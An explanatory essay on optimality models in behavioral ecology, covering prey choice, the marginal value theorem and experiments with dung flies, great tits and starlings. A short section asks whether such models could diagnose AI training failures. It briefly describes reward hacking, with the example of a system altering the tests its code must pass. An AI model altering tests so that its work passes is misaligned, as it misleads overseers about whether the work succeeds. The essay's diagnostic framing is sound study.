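# Optimality models in behavioral ecology as a test of adaptation, and their use in diagnosing AI failures

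## What an optimality model is and what biologists use it to show

An optimality model is a calculation of the best thing an organism could do in a given situation, given what it is able to do. Behavioral ecologists, who study how an animal's behavior affects its survival and reproduction, use these models to test claims about evolution. They start with a guess that natural selection shaped some behavior for a particular job, such as gathering food quickly. They then calculate how an animal would behave if it did that job as well as it could, and compare the result with what real animals do. A close match supports the guess, while a poor match means that some part of it is wrong. Researchers spend much of their effort finding out which part.

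Biologists have used the method mostly to study foraging, the search for food, but also to study how long animals spend mating and how parents divide resources between sons and daughters.

### Adaptations and byproducts

An adaptation is a trait that exists because natural selection favored it for a particular effect, while a byproduct exists because it came along with something else that selection favored. Animals have hearts because pumping blood kept their ancestors alive. The noise a heart makes is a byproduct of the pumping, even though doctors find it useful. *Sex and Death* (Sterelny and Griffiths, 1999), an introduction to the philosophy of biology, gives the eye-blink reflex as an example of an adaptation for protecting the eye. Raising the eyebrows in surprise widens the field of view and also stretches the skin around the eyes, but nobody thinks the stretching helped people reproduce.

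A trait's current usefulness is not a reliable guide to whether it is an adaptation. Reading is very useful, but people have been reading for only a few thousand years, and they almost certainly do it with mental abilities that evolved earlier for other purposes. On Sterelny and Griffiths's account, the human appendix is an adaptation that is no longer useful. Selection favored it because it housed bacteria that broke down cellulose, which humans no longer need. Even a trait with an obvious role in an animal's life may not have evolved for that role. Female spotted hyenas use their greatly enlarged clitoris in greeting ceremonies, but it grew large as a side effect of selection for aggression and the hormones behind it.

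Behavior raises the same difficulty. Suppose a bird flies south every autumn. The flight may be an adaptation for escaping the cold. But if the bird's closest relatives all live in the south year-round, then flying north to eat the abundant food of a short summer is the newer behavior in its lineage, and the return trip may be little more than a consequence of it. The autumn flight keeps the bird from freezing under either explanation, so observing that it stays warm cannot show which history is correct.

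Some biologists define a trait's function as what it contributes to survival and reproduction now, because they doubt that anyone can reliably reconstruct the evolutionary past. This makes functions easier to establish, but a function defined this way no longer explains why the trait is there. Most users of optimality models want that explanation, so they measure how living animals perform and draw conclusions about their ancestors. Those conclusions are only as good as the resemblance between past and present conditions. For example, someone who tested a polar bear's camouflage against the gray concrete of a zoo would wrongly conclude that its white coat has nothing to do with hiding.

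George C. Williams, whose 1966 book *Adaptation and Natural Selection* shaped much of this discussion, called adaptation an "onerous concept". Lloyd's *Adaptation* explains that he meant the burden of proof falls on whoever claims that a trait is an adaptation, and that pointing to a benefit is not enough to meet it. An optimality model is one way to try to meet that burden.

### The inference

Individuals in a population differ in how they do some job, and their offspring tend to inherit the difference. Those who do the job better leave more offspring, so selection makes their way of doing it more common. If this continues long enough without interference, the usual behavior in the population should end up close to the best available one. A biologist can often work out that best behavior from facts about the animal's body and surroundings, before measuring what the animal does.

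That independence makes the test strong. A behavior that selection shaped for some job should be close to the optimum calculated for that job. A byproduct could be close too, but only by luck, and a more exact prediction would take more luck to match.

Lloyd gives the example of the yellow dung fly. Males look for females on cow pats and mate with more than one. A male has to copulate long enough to displace the sperm that earlier males left in the female, and how well he can do this depends on his size. But the longer he stays, the less time he has to find another female, who may be on a distant pat. Geoff Parker and his colleagues calculated how long a male should stay, given his size and the distance to other pats. They then altered the males and the mating opportunities experimentally, and the flies copulated for about as long as the calculation predicted. If copulation time were just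 a side effect of, say, how fast a fly's muscles tire, there would be no reason for it to depend on the distance between pats.

### Options, currency and constraints

Every optimality model makes three kinds of assumption, about decisions, currency and constraints. Green credits the biologist David Stephens with this classification in *The Future of Optimal Foraging Theory*.

The decision assumption lists the options that the model compares to find the best one. For the dung fly, these are all the lengths of time a male might spend on one female. If the biologist leaves a behavior off the list, the model cannot identify it as the best.

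The currency is the measurable quantity that the biologist assumes the behavior maximizes. For the fly it is roughly the number of eggs a male fertilizes per minute, counting the minutes he spends traveling and searching. For a feeding animal it is very often energy gained per minute.

Constraints are limits that the model takes as fixed. The fly cannot displace sperm faster than his body allows, and he cannot move the cow pats closer together. Given these constraints, biologists can calculate the value of each option in the model's currency, and the optimum is the option with the highest value. Optimality is therefore relative to the options available. A dung fly that could be in two places at once would do better than any real fly, but no real fly has that option. Biologists call a trait locally optimal when it is better than the alternatives open to that kind of organism.

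The currency stands in for fitness, which is an organism's expected contribution to later generations. The contribution is "expected" because a well-built animal may die young in a flood without having been any less fit. Natural selection tends to increase fitness, so ideally a model would maximize it directly. Pyke (2019), in *Optimal Foraging Theory*, explains that this rarely happens because fitness is so hard to measure. To learn how the time an animal spends at each feeding place affects its fitness, an experimenter would have to impose different times on different animals and count their surviving young, and Pyke finds it hard even to imagine such an experiment. Energy gained per minute is much easier to measure. It is a sensible substitute for fitness in a hummingbird, whose nectar is almost entirely a source of energy, but a poor one in an animal whose food varies in nutrients or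 may be poisonous, or which risks being eaten while it eats.

A biologist can get all three parts of the model right and still set the animal the wrong problem. Green suggests that people who run foraging experiments should ask whether the problem is realistic, whether the animal is answering the same question as the experimenter, and whether it matters what the animal does.

### The phenotypic gambit

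Biologists deliberately leave genes out of optimality models. They study the phenotype, an organism's observable traits, including its behavior, and assume that the genetic details will not stop the best option from spreading. In 1984 the biologist Alan Grafen named this assumption the phenotypic gambit.

Osinga and Marshall describe the gambit as treating selection as if each trait were controlled by a single haploid locus, a place in the genome of which each individual carries one copy. Offspring then do what their parent did, which makes the effect of selection easy to calculate. If one option yields 1 percent more offspring than another, the ratio of its users to the others grows by a factor of 1.01 each generation. Starting from one user in a hundred, it takes about 920 generations to reach ninety-nine in a hundred. The better option always reaches that share eventually, though it takes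 much longer in elephants than in flies.

The way a trait is inherited can prevent the best phenotype from spreading to a whole population. The best-known case is the gene variant that causes sickle-cell disease. In places with malaria, people with one copy of the variant and one ordinary copy do best, because they resist malaria without having sickle-cell disease. But when two such people have children, on average only half the children inherit the same combination. A quarter get two ordinary copies and a quarter get two sickle copies, so the best phenotype cannot become universal, however strongly selection favors it.

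Researchers disagree about how often this spoils the prediction. *Recombinant inbred systems can advance research in behavioral ecology* accepts that biologists can study the costs and benefits of a behavior without reference to genetics, but cites cases in which the gambit gave the wrong answer. Rubin (2016), in *The phenotypic gambit*, argues that the way genes map onto traits can change the course of evolution qualitatively, and that agreement between the simple prediction and the real outcome may not be robust even in the long run.

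The gambit can also be checked directly. *Exploring the genetics of nestling personality traits in a wild passerine bird* tested whether the observed correlations among the behavioral traits of blue tit chicks reflected the underlying genetic correlations. They did for the set of traits as a whole, but for aggression when handled and docility, the observed correlation was −0.46 and the genetic one −0.75. The genetic link between these two traits is therefore much stronger than the chicks' behavior suggests, and it would be harder for selection to change one without changing the other. A model that treated docility as free to vary by itself would miss this. *The inclusive fitness controversy* defines a gambit as "an opening bet". A biologist makes it to get a prediction, and if the prediction fails, the gambit is one of the assumptions that may be wrong.

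### How the method developed

Optimality models first flourished in optimal foraging theory, which began with two papers printed back to back in the November–December 1966 issue of *The American Naturalist*. Robert MacArthur and Eric Pianka asked how an animal's best choice of prey and feeding places would affect the range of resources it uses. John Emlen built an explicit mathematical model of which prey a forager should take. All three were ecologists who hoped that individual behavior would help explain larger ecological patterns. Green calls the mathematics in both papers rather crude.

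Clearer models followed over the next ten years. In 1976 Eric Charnov published the marginal value theorem, a rule for when a forager should leave a feeding patch it is depleting. Thomas Schoener reviewed the young field in 1971, and Graham Pyke, Ronald Pulliam and Charnov reviewed it again in 1977, sorting a forager's problems into four: which prey to take, which patches to search, how long to stay in a patch, and how to move around. The third major review, a 1986 book by David Stephens and John Krebs, marked the end of what Green regards as the theory's heyday. Green also noticed that the three reviews contain about 700 references but share only two, the 1966 papers.

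Green and Pyke give different accounts of what happened afterward. Green found far more recent papers using the phrase "foraging behavior" than "optimal foraging", and concluded that a more or less theory-free approach had become the popular one. Pyke counted papers related to the theory itself and found that the yearly number was still rising. Both could be right if the study of foraging as a whole grew faster than its theoretical part.

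The method also drew criticism. In 1979 Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin attacked the habit of explaining every trait as an adaptation, and in 1987 G. J. Pierce and J. G. Ollason dismissed optimal foraging theory as a complete waste of time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism*, elements of the dispute were already present in the nineteenth century, and two founders of modern evolutionary theory, Ronald Fisher and Sewall Wright, disagreed about it around 1930. Fisher treated natural selection as the only important influence on how traits evolve, while Wright thought other causes also had a large influence.

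### Useful, shaped by selection, optimal

Much of the dispute comes from confusing the claims that a trait is useful, that selection shaped it, and that it is optimal. Reading and the appendix show that either of the first two claims can be true of a trait when the other is false. The difference between being shaped by selection and being optimal is less obvious, and *Optimality Models and the Test of Adaptationism* (Orzack and Sober 1994) did the most to make it precise.

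Orzack and Sober begin with a weak claim, that selection played some role in a trait's evolution. This is true of most traits, so it is not very informative. Suppose a gene variant gives its carriers a tiny advantage *s* in a population of effective size *N* (roughly, the number of individuals who breed). The variant also becomes more or less common by chance, because some carriers happen to have more offspring than others, and this random drift is stronger in small populations. If 2*Ns* is much less than 1, drift outweighs selection. With an advantage of one in a thousand and 50 breeding individuals, 2*Ns* is 0.1, so selection is acting but can be ignored when predicting what will happen. With 50,000 individuals, 2*Ns* is 100, and ignoring selection would be a serious mistake. Orzack and Sober would then call selection an important cause.

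Calling a trait optimal is a stronger claim still. Selection must be sufficient to explain the trait, so that adding drift, mutation or genetic limits to the model would not significantly improve its predictions, and the trait must be the best of the local alternatives. Selection can be important without making a trait optimal. In sickle-cell inheritance, selection affects the variant's frequency so strongly that no one could predict it without accounting for selection, yet most people in the population do not have the best phenotype.

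Biologists differ in which of these claims they build optimality models to establish. Critics charge that modelers assume the traits they study are optimal. Orzack and Sober report that modelers usually deny this but admit to assuming that the traits have some kind of adaptive explanation. Modelers who make that assumption use a model to find out what a behavior is for, by identifying the currency and constraints that best account for what the animals do. Orzack and Sober want models to show whether the behavior is optimal as well. Philosophers draw a related distinction between empirical adaptationism, the view that selection is powerful enough to explain most traits largely on its own, and methodological adaptationism, the view that looking for adaptation first is the most efficient way to study a trait, whatever the explanation turns out to be. A biologist can use optimality models while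 holding only the methodological view.

### The question for trained AI systems

Developers train many AI systems by a process similar enough to selection to raise a similar question. They put the system in a training environment, which consists of tasks and rules for scoring its attempts. Each attempt earns a numerical score, called a reward. The training procedure then adjusts the system's policy, its mapping from situations to actions, so that behavior that scored well becomes more likely and behavior that scored badly becomes less likely. Sometimes a system learns to earn high reward in a way its designers did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking. For instance, a system rewarded for writing programs that pass a set of tests might learn to alter the tests. That failure looks like an adaptation to the scoring rule. Other failures may be more like the noise of the heart, side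 effects of training that never earned any reward themselves. Because developers wrote the scoring rule, they do not have to infer it, as biologists may have to infer past selection from how extinct ancestors lived. Could someone therefore calculate the behavior that would earn the most reward, compare it with what the system does, and tell the failures that reward shaped from the side effects?

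## Setting up the model: which prey an animal should take

A bird looking for food comes across a small beetle. It could spend a few seconds eating the beetle or keep looking for something better. Biologists use the prey-choice model to calculate which it should do. "Prey" here means any food that comes in separate items, such as beetles or seeds. Emlen's 1966 model was an early version, and Green credits Pulliam (1974) and Charnov (1976) with clearer ones.

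### What the model assumes

Whenever the bird meets a prey item, it can take or leave it. For each type of prey, the biologist considers every probability of taking it, from 0 (the bird always leaves it) to 1 (always takes it), and looks for the combination of probabilities that does best.

The model covers only which items the bird should take when it finds them, a narrower question than what it should eat. Stephens (1990), in *Foraging Theory*, points out that an animal's diet also depends on where and how it searches. Someone who found a bird's stomach full of beetles could not tell whether the bird preferred beetles or had been searching where beetles live, so Stephens suggests that watching animals feed may be the most informative way to study their choices.

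The biologist also has to sort prey into types the way the animal would. Large and small caterpillars of one species may be different types to a bird. A tasty insect and the foul-tasting one it mimics are the same type if the bird cannot tell them apart.

The currency is the long-term average rate of net energy intake, which is the energy the animal gains minus the energy it spends, divided by the total time it spends searching and eating. Energy per item doesn't include time, so an animal that maximized it might spend an hour cracking one large nut when smaller food was plentiful nearby. Energy per minute of eating leaves out search time. The long-term rate omits other things that matter to some animals, such as the danger of starving before nightfall.

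Stephens lists the constraints, and there is something to be said for each of them as a starting point:

- The animal cannot search while it is handling an item, that is, catching, preparing and eating it. This is reasonable for a bird that has to look at the shell it is hammering.
- It meets items one at a time and at random, so its chance of meeting one in the next second is the same however long it has been waiting. Prey that lie scattered independently of each other would produce roughly this pattern.
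- Each type of prey has a fixed energy value, handling time and encounter rate.
- Meeting an item and leaving it costs no time or energy. This is close to true if the bird can recognize the item at a glance.
- The animal knows all these values and recognizes each type on sight. An animal that has fed in the same stable place for a long time might come close.

### The long-run rate

Suppose an animal can eat two types of prey. An item of type 1 yields energy e1 and takes h1 seconds to handle, and the animal meets L1 such items per second of searching. Type 2 has the values e2, h2 and L2. The profitability of a type is its energy divided by its handling time, e/h, and type 1 is the more profitable.

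In one second of searching, an animal that takes everything meets on average L1 items of type 1, which yield L1e1 units of energy and take L1h1 seconds to handle. It also meets L2 items of type 2, which yield L2e2 and take L2h2 seconds. Its total time is the second of searching plus the handling, so its long-run rate is

R = (L1e1 + L2e2) / (1 + L1h1 + L2h2).

An animal that takes only the better type loses the energy from type 2 but saves the time it would have spent on it. Its rate is

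R = L1e1 / (1 + L1h1).

The animal should take both types if the rate from taking both is higher:

(L1e1 + L2e2) / (1 + L1h1 + L2h2) > L1e1 / (1 + L1h1).

Multiplying both sides by both denominators and removing the terms that appear on each side leaves

L2e2(1 + L1h1) > L1e1L2h2.

Dividing by L2h2(1 + L1h1) then gives the rule:

e2/h2 > L1e1 / (1 + L1h1).

The left side is what the animal gains per second while eating a poorer item. The right side is what it would gain per second if it ignored poorer items and kept looking for better ones. The animal should take the poorer item only if the left side is larger.

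### An example

Let e1 = 10, h1 = 2 seconds, e2 = 4 and h2 = 2 seconds. The better type then has a profitability of 5 units per second and the poorer type has 2. The animal should ignore the poorer type when 10L1/(1 + 2L1) is more than 2. This happens when L1 is more than 1/3, meaning the better type turns up more often than once every 3 seconds of searching.

The table gives the long-run rate, in units of energy per second, on both sides of that threshold.

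| Better type turns up every | Takes only the better type | Takes both, poorer type every 2 s | Takes both, poorer type every 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 1.43 | 1.67 | 1.85 |
| 3 s | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 s | 2.50 | 2.33 | 2.17 |

When the better type is scarce, an animal gains energy faster by taking both types than by taking only the better one. When the better type is common, taking both slows its energy gain, and slows it more if the poorer type is common too, because the animal spends more of its time on poorer items. When a better item takes exactly 3 seconds to find on average, the animal gains energy at the same rate whether it takes poorer items or ignores them.

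### What the model predicts

The animal should rank prey by profitability and add types to its diet in that order. Ranking by energy alone can give the wrong order. For example, a middle type worth 3 units that takes 1 second to eat contains less energy than the poorer type, but it ranks higher because its profitability is 3 units per second, compared with 2 for the poorer type. If the better and middle types each turn up every 5 seconds, an animal eating only those two earns 1.63 units per second. This is less than the poorer type's profitability, so the animal should eat the poorer type too. If the middle type instead turns up every second, the animal earns 2.08 units per second and should leave the poorer type alone.

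The animal should also either always take the poorer type or always ignore it. Suppose it takes the poorer type with probability p. Its rate is then (L1e1 + pL2e2)/(1 + L1h1 + pL2h2). As p goes from 0 to 1, this rate either rises steadily or falls steadily, depending on which side of the threshold the animal is on. The best value of p is therefore 0 or 1, except exactly at the threshold. Cressman, Krivan and colleagues (2014) find this "zero-one" or "bang-bang" rule in Pulliam's work.

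The abundance of the poorer type, L2, should not affect whether the animal takes it, because L2 appears in the formula for the rate but cancels out of the rule. This is probably the model's least intuitive prediction, since one might expect an animal surrounded by mediocre food to start eating it.

### Great tits at a moving belt

Krebs, Erichsen and colleagues (1977), in *Optimal prey selection in the Great Tit (Parus major)*, tested these predictions on five captive great tits. They made two types of prey from mealworms, one profitable and one unprofitable, and sent both past the birds on a moving belt. The belt suits the model well because the experimenters control how often each type comes past and a bird cannot use up the supply by eating.

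When both types came past rarely, the birds took both. When the profitable type came past more often, they ignored the unprofitable type, however often that type came past, as the model predicts. But instead of switching in a single step from taking everything to being selective, they went through a stage in which they took some of the poorer items and left others, which biologists call a partial preference.

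Berec, Krivan and Berec (2003), in *Are great tits (Parus major) really optimal foragers?*, ran a belt test at four encounter rates. They presented the two types in random order, as the model requires, whereas birds in some earlier experiments could have predicted which item was coming next. In 95 percent of cases, the birds ate the better type when they met it. When the better type was scarcer than the critical value, the model predicted that birds would take every poorer item, and in 77 percent of cases their behavior did not differ statistically from that. Above the critical value, their behavior differed statistically from taking everything in 67 percent of cases.

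That last figure is weaker evidence for the model than it may seem. The model predicts that above the threshold the birds will refuse the poorer type altogether, and taking noticeably fewer than all of them is a much weaker result. None of the birds ever dropped the poorer type completely. Their behavior changed in the direction the model predicts but did not reach the predicted optimum.

Stephens reports a similar pattern in other experiments. A preference for more profitable prey is almost universal, but the results have consistently contradicted the all-or-nothing prediction. The evidence is mixed on the prediction that the abundance of the poorer type does not matter, though he thinks this prediction does fairly well if one gives the better studies more weight.

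The prediction that animals prefer profitable food does little to separate this model from others, because many models in which getting more food in less time is a benefit would predict the same. The psychologist Russell Gray dismissed the prediction as trivially obvious. Schoener fairly replied that before foraging theory it had not been obvious to ecologists, who were mainly arguing about whether animals were selective at all. The predictions about thresholds and about the poorer type's abundance are riskier, so they are stronger tests of the model.

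### Why animals might switch gradually

Partial preferences might just come from averaging data across birds. If one bird switches when good prey turn up every 4 seconds and another when they turn up every 2 seconds, their average will change gradually even though each bird switched sharply. Plotting each bird separately would show the sharp switches.

A bird may also be slightly inconsistent. Stephens notes that the all-or-nothing prediction disappears as soon as the model allows any variation in an animal's choices. Mistakes near the threshold also reduce a bird's intake only slightly. In the example, if the better type turns up every 2.5 seconds and the poorer type every 2, a bird that takes everything gains 2.14 units per second, about 4 percent less than the 2.22 it would gain by taking only the better type. If the better type turns up every second, the loss is 10 percent. If partial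 preferences occur because mistakes reduce intake so little, birds should take fewer poor items as the loss from taking them grows.

Krebs and colleagues suggested that the birds were sampling each type to find out how common and how profitable it was. A bird can learn how common an item is by watching it go past, so sampling seems a better explanation for eating poor items when the bird is unsure what they are worth. One way to test this is to leave the belt on the same setting for a long time. The bird should eat fewer poor items as it learns their value. If the experimenter then changes what the poor items contain, sampling should increase again.

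Birds may also mistake one type for the other, most likely when the prey are cryptic, meaning hard to see or recognize. In *Lagging partial preference for cryptic prey*, Getty and Krebs treated the bird's task as a signal detection problem, in which an observer has to decide from ambiguous evidence whether something is there. In their model, the best probability of attack can lie anywhere between 0 and 1 and depends on the relative frequency of the prey types, because an item that might be either type is more likely to be worth eating where most items are good. When the frequencies changed unpredictably, great tits changed their probability of attack in the predicted direction, but slowly. Their behavior best suited the average conditions over a span of hours, reaching back into the previous day. To test whether mistaken identity explains partial preferences in another experiment, a researcher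 could make the two types easier to tell apart, say by coloring them differently, and see whether the switch becomes sharper.

Another possible explanation for the slow response is that birds misjudge how often they meet good prey. Křivan (2010), in *Evolutionary stability of optimal foraging*, lists proposals of this kind, including errors in estimating encounter rates and limits on memory. A bird that remembers only its last few encounters will think good prey are common after a lucky run and scarce after an unlucky one. An experimenter could test for this by keeping the average encounter rate the same and comparing what birds do after each kind of run. A bird that relied on the long-term average would behave the same way after both.

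An animal's knowledge can also be limited in space. Berec and Křivan (2000), in *A mechanistic model for partial preferences*, simulated a predator that knows the densities of its two kinds of prey only within the range of its senses. Because prey numbers vary from place to place, the predator may do best to eat poorer prey in one spot and ignore it in another. Over the whole habitat, the probability that it accepts poorer prey falls gradually as better prey become more common. An experiment could test this by comparing evenly spread prey with clumped prey at the same average density. The switch to ignoring poorer prey should be sharper when prey are evenly spread.

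In Křivan's explanation, animals can sometimes take poorer prey without being ignorant or mistaken, because predators that share a food supply deplete the better prey. With few predators, good prey stay common and every predator should specialize on them. As predators become more numerous, good prey decline to the threshold density, where taking and leaving poorer prey give the same return. In Křivan's model, predators then accept poorer prey some of the time, and more often as their numbers grow, until they accept every poorer item they encounter. Researchers could test this by changing how many foragers share a supply that they can deplete. The explanation cannot account for the great tits' behavior, though, because no bird's feeding affected what came down the belt.

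### When the assumptions fail

Explanations based on sampling, mistakes or poor memory all drop the assumption that the animal knows the values. The other assumptions can fail too, and each failure should produce a different pattern in the data.

Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2013), in *Context-Dependent Preferences in Starlings*, note that foragers typically meet opportunities that they pursue or skip, but occasionally face several alternatives at once. Ranking prey by profitability can then lead to the wrong choice. Suppose a bird that averages 1.5 units per second sees a large item worth 10 units that takes 2 seconds to eat, next to a small one worth 3 units that takes half a second. The small item is more profitable, at 6 units per second against 5. But if the bird eats the small item and loses the large one, it will have only about 5.25 units after 2 seconds, including what it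 finds in the remaining 1.5 seconds, so it should take the large item. To a researcher who applied the one-at-a-time model, the bird would appear to have chosen the worse prey.

The order in which items arrive may not be random either. If a good item always follows closely behind a poor one, a bird that stops to eat the poor item may miss the good one, so it should be pickier than the model predicts. If the next good item is always a long way off, the bird can eat the poor one and lose nothing. A bird that responds to these patterns will choose differently depending on what has just gone past, even when the average encounter rates stay the same. Belt experiments that present items in a regular order can have this problem, which Berec and colleagues avoided by using a random order.

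Some animals can search for the next item while still chewing, so handling takes up less of their foraging time than the model assumes. If the animals in the example could search just as well during half of their handling time, each item would in effect take 1 second to handle instead of 2. They should then keep taking the poorer type until the better one turned up every 1.5 seconds, not every 3. An observer using the full handling time would think they were accepting too much poor food. But the observer would also find them gaining energy faster than the formula allows, which would not happen if they were only choosing badly.

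Finally, it may take time to recognize an item. Green mentions later versions of the model in which animals make mistakes in identifying prey, or in which identifying it takes time or effort. Suppose that identifying an item takes a tenth of a second and the better type turns up every 2 seconds. Only a choosy bird has to identify everything it meets. If the poorer type also turns up every 2 seconds, the choosy bird does better than one that eats everything, earning 2.38 units per second against 2.33. If the poorer type turns up only every 10 seconds, the choosy bird earns 2.43 and the other bird 2.45, because checking every item takes more time than avoiding the few bad ones saves. The abundance of the poorer type now matters, and birds should refuse it when it is common and accept it when it is rare. If birds ate mediocre food because it was common, we would see the opposite pattern.

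Biologists therefore need to check that a model's assumptions hold for the animal before they conclude much from a poor fit. Dunning (1990), in *Meeting the Assumptions of Foraging Models*, gives this advice about models of when to leave a feeding patch. He argues that many bird species may not meet the restrictive assumptions of one such model, the marginal value theorem, and prefers models whose assumptions are closer to how birds forage.

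## Deriving a number to test: when to leave a feeding patch

The prey-choice model predicts whether a bird should take a type of food or leave it. When the decision is about how much, a model can predict a number. A bird picking berries finds them quickly at first, then more slowly as the easy ones run out. At some point it would do better to fly to another bush, although it eats nothing on the way. Ecologists call the bush a patch, meaning a place with food surrounded by ground without any. Charnov's marginal value theorem gives the best moment to leave.

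### The marginal value theorem

Let T be the travel time between patches, and let g(t) be the energy an animal has gained after t seconds in a patch. The graph of g against t is called the gain curve. It rises steeply at first and flattens as the animal uses up the food. One round of traveling and feeding takes T + t seconds and yields g(t), so the long-run rate is

R(t) = g(t) / (T + t).

To find the best t, differentiate R and set the result to zero:

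[g'(t)(T + t) − g(t)] / (T + t)² = 0.

Here g'(t) is the slope of the gain curve, which is the rate at which the animal is gaining energy at that moment. The fraction is zero when its top is zero, so

g'(t) = g(t) / (T + t).

The right side is the long-run rate, so the animal should leave when its current rate in the patch has fallen to its average rate, travel included. As long as the gain curve keeps flattening, the numerator falls steadily as t increases. R therefore rises until the two rates are equal and declines afterward, so it is highest at that moment.

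The reasoning also works without calculus. If an animal averages 1.5 units per second and its patch is still yielding 2, another second there raises the average. Once the patch yields only 1, another second lowers it.

A graph also gives the best time to leave. The horizontal axis shows time, with zero at the moment the animal enters the patch. A straight line starts on this axis T seconds to the left of zero, when the animal set out, and meets the gain curve at time t. The line rises by g(t) over a distance of T + t, so its slope is the long-run rate of an animal that leaves at time t. The steepest line that still reaches the curve only just touches it, and the point of contact, or tangent point, marks the best time to leave. If the trip is longer, the line starts further to the left and touches the curve later, so the animal should stay longer.

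### An example

Let g(t) = 30t/(t + 10). The patch holds 30 units, and the animal gets half of them in the first 10 seconds. The slope is 300/(t + 10)², so the condition for leaving is

300/(t + 10)² = 30t / [(t + 10)(T + t)].

Multiplying out gives 10(T + t) = t(t + 10), which simplifies to t² = 10T. The best stay is the square root of 10T, which is 20 seconds for a travel time of 40 seconds and 30 seconds for a travel time of 90 seconds.

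The table shows what happens at different leaving times when travel takes 40 seconds.

| Leaves after | Energy gained | Current rate on leaving | Long-run rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 15 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| 20 s | 20 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 30 s | 22.5 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| 40 s | 24 | 0.12 | 0.30 |

An animal that leaves after 20 seconds in the patch has gained 20 units in 60 seconds, including travel, a rate of 1/3. The slope of the gain curve at that point is 300/900, also 1/3. Leaving 10 seconds too early lowers the animal's long-run rate by 10 percent, while staying 10 seconds too long lowers it by less than 4 percent. An animal unsure of the optimum would therefore do better to risk staying too long than leaving too early, and people in patch experiments often do overstay.

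Doubling the food in every patch would not change the best stay, because it doubles both the current rate and the average rate, so they still meet at 20 seconds. Richness affects the best stay only when patches differ. Suppose half the patches hold 30 units and half hold 15, and travel still takes 40 seconds. The animal should leave every patch when its current rate falls to the average for the whole habitat, now about 0.25 units per second. It should therefore stay about 24 seconds in a rich patch and 14 in a poor one. The stay in a rich patch is longer than when every patch held 30 units because the alternatives are now worse.

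### How long a dung fly should mate

The theorem applies to any gain with diminishing returns. *How optimal foragers should respond to habitat changes* lists uses that include how many eggs to lay and how long a virus should wait before bursting the bacterium it has infected. For a male yellow dung fly, the patch is a female and the gain is the share of her eggs that he fertilizes. Travel time corresponds to the time he spends guarding her while she lays and then finding another female.

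*Evolutionary insight from a humble fly* (Simmons, Parker and Hosken, 2020) reviews how researchers measured each quantity. They estimated the gain curve by interrupting matings with females that had already mated. The longer a male had been copulating, the more of the eggs he fertilized, but each extra minute added less than the one before. They used field observations to estimate the average time a male spends searching and guarding. The theorem predicted a copulation of 42 minutes from these two measurements, and the observed average was about 36. A male's best choice also depends slightly on what other males do, but adding this to the model gave a similar result.

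Stopping six minutes short of the optimum barely lowers a male's fertilization rate. Charnov and Parker (1995), in *Dimensionless invariants from foraging theory's marginal value theorem*, write the gain curve as 1 − e^(−ct), where c is the rate at which the male's sperm replaces what the female has stored. For this curve the theorem's condition becomes e^(ct) = 1 + c(T + t). They put ct at about 2.2, which for a 36-minute copulation makes c about 0.061 per minute. A 42-minute optimum then corresponds to about 155 minutes of searching and guarding. With these values, a male that stops at 36 minutes instead of 42 fertilizes eggs at a rate less than 1 percent below the maximum, so selection for the last six minutes would be weak.

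Male size offered a further test. Large males transfer sperm faster and spend less time finding and guarding a female, so they should mate for less time than small males, and they do. An early model assumed that incoming sperm directly pushed out the sperm already in the female's storage organs. It predicted the durations well except for very small males, which mated for much less time than predicted. Tissue studies and isotope labeling then showed that the male deposits sperm in an outer chamber, and movements of the female's ducts carry it into storage. A simulation of this process came close to the observed durations for males of all natural sizes. The evidence for the new mechanism came from anatomy, so the better fit was not simply the result of adjusting the curve to match the small males.

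Ward (1993), in *Females influence sperm storage and use in the yellow dung fly*, criticized the standard procedure for measuring the gain curve. The second male mates soon after the first, which Ward argued gives the female little chance to influence whose sperm she stores. Ward left a day between matings and followed six females through three clutches. Larger second males fathered all the offspring, while smaller ones started with a low share that rose over the clutches. Ward concluded that females favor the sperm of larger males. Simmons and colleagues reply that Ward stopped every mating at 20 minutes, about half the normal length, which favors large males because they transfer sperm faster. This seems enough to explain the large males' advantage, but it explains less well why the small males' share rose.

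Another disagreement concerns what limits the male. *On the copulation duration of the yellow dung fly* assumes that he maximizes his success over a whole day with a limited supply of sperm. It predicts that well-fed males should mate for longer, which a model in which only time is limited would not predict.

### Starlings and a mealworm dispenser

An experimenter can avoid arguments about the gain curve by building the patch. Alejandro Kacelnik did this in a field experiment published in 1984 and described in *Starlings exploiting patches* (Cuthill, Kacelnik and colleagues, 1990). He trained wild parent starlings to collect mealworms for their chicks from a dispenser that made them wait longer for each successive worm in a visit. Because he had programmed these delays, he knew the gain curve. He changed the travel time by moving the feeder nearer to or further from the nest, and he counted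 the worms a bird took before flying home.

The birds took more worms when the feeder was farther away, and the average number per visit closely matched the number that would maximize their rate of gain. A laboratory version gave the same result. The birds traveled by flying back and forth between two perches and worked for food by hopping on another perch, with each reward requiring more hops than the last.

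Kacelnik compared several versions of the model. Versions can differ in whether they subtract the energy a bird spends. Suppose the bird in the earlier example uses 0.1 units per second more when flying than when feeding. If it maximizes its net gain, its best stay rises from 20 seconds to 23 when travel takes 40 seconds, and from 30 to 41 when travel takes 90. Both versions predict longer stays at more distant patches, so they can be distinguished only by the exact lengths of stay they predict, which differ more at long distances.

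### Why a number is a stronger test than a direction

Many studies have tested only the direction of the prediction, which is that animals stay longer at a patch when they have to travel further to reach it. Angerbjörn, Hammarskiöld and Hynge (1984), in *Effects of distance in central place foraging in Starlings*, watched wild starlings feeding their young and found that the birds spent longer at feeding places further from the nest. Richard Cowie's great tits also stayed longer when patches were further apart. Teaching material from Stewart Calculus describes a field experiment in which Cibula and Zimmerman moved flowers further apart and bumblebees spent longer on each one.

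These results fit the theorem, but they also fit much simpler explanations in which the bird doesn't weigh staying in this patch against moving to the next. A bird might stay longer after a long flight because it is tired. Or it might fill its crop, the pouch where birds store food, to the same level at every visit. It would then eat more after a long trip because the crop has had more time to empty.

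Cuthill and colleagues tested the topping-up explanation in the laboratory. They gave starlings a patch that delivered up to five rewards, one for every five hops, and then nothing. A bird topping up its crop should still take more after a long trip, whereas a bird maximizing its rate should take all five every time, because the fifth reward requires no more hops than the first. The birds usually took all five after both long and short trips.

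A numerical prediction rules out more alternatives than a directional one, because a wrong model is much less likely to get the duration right by luck than the direction. In the dung fly, Ward notes that a copulation of only 5 minutes is normally enough for over 95 percent of the eggs to hatch if the female lays immediately. Someone who thought the male only needed to supply enough sperm might therefore have predicted about 5 minutes. The theorem predicted 42 minutes because it took into account earlier males' sperm and the long search for another female.

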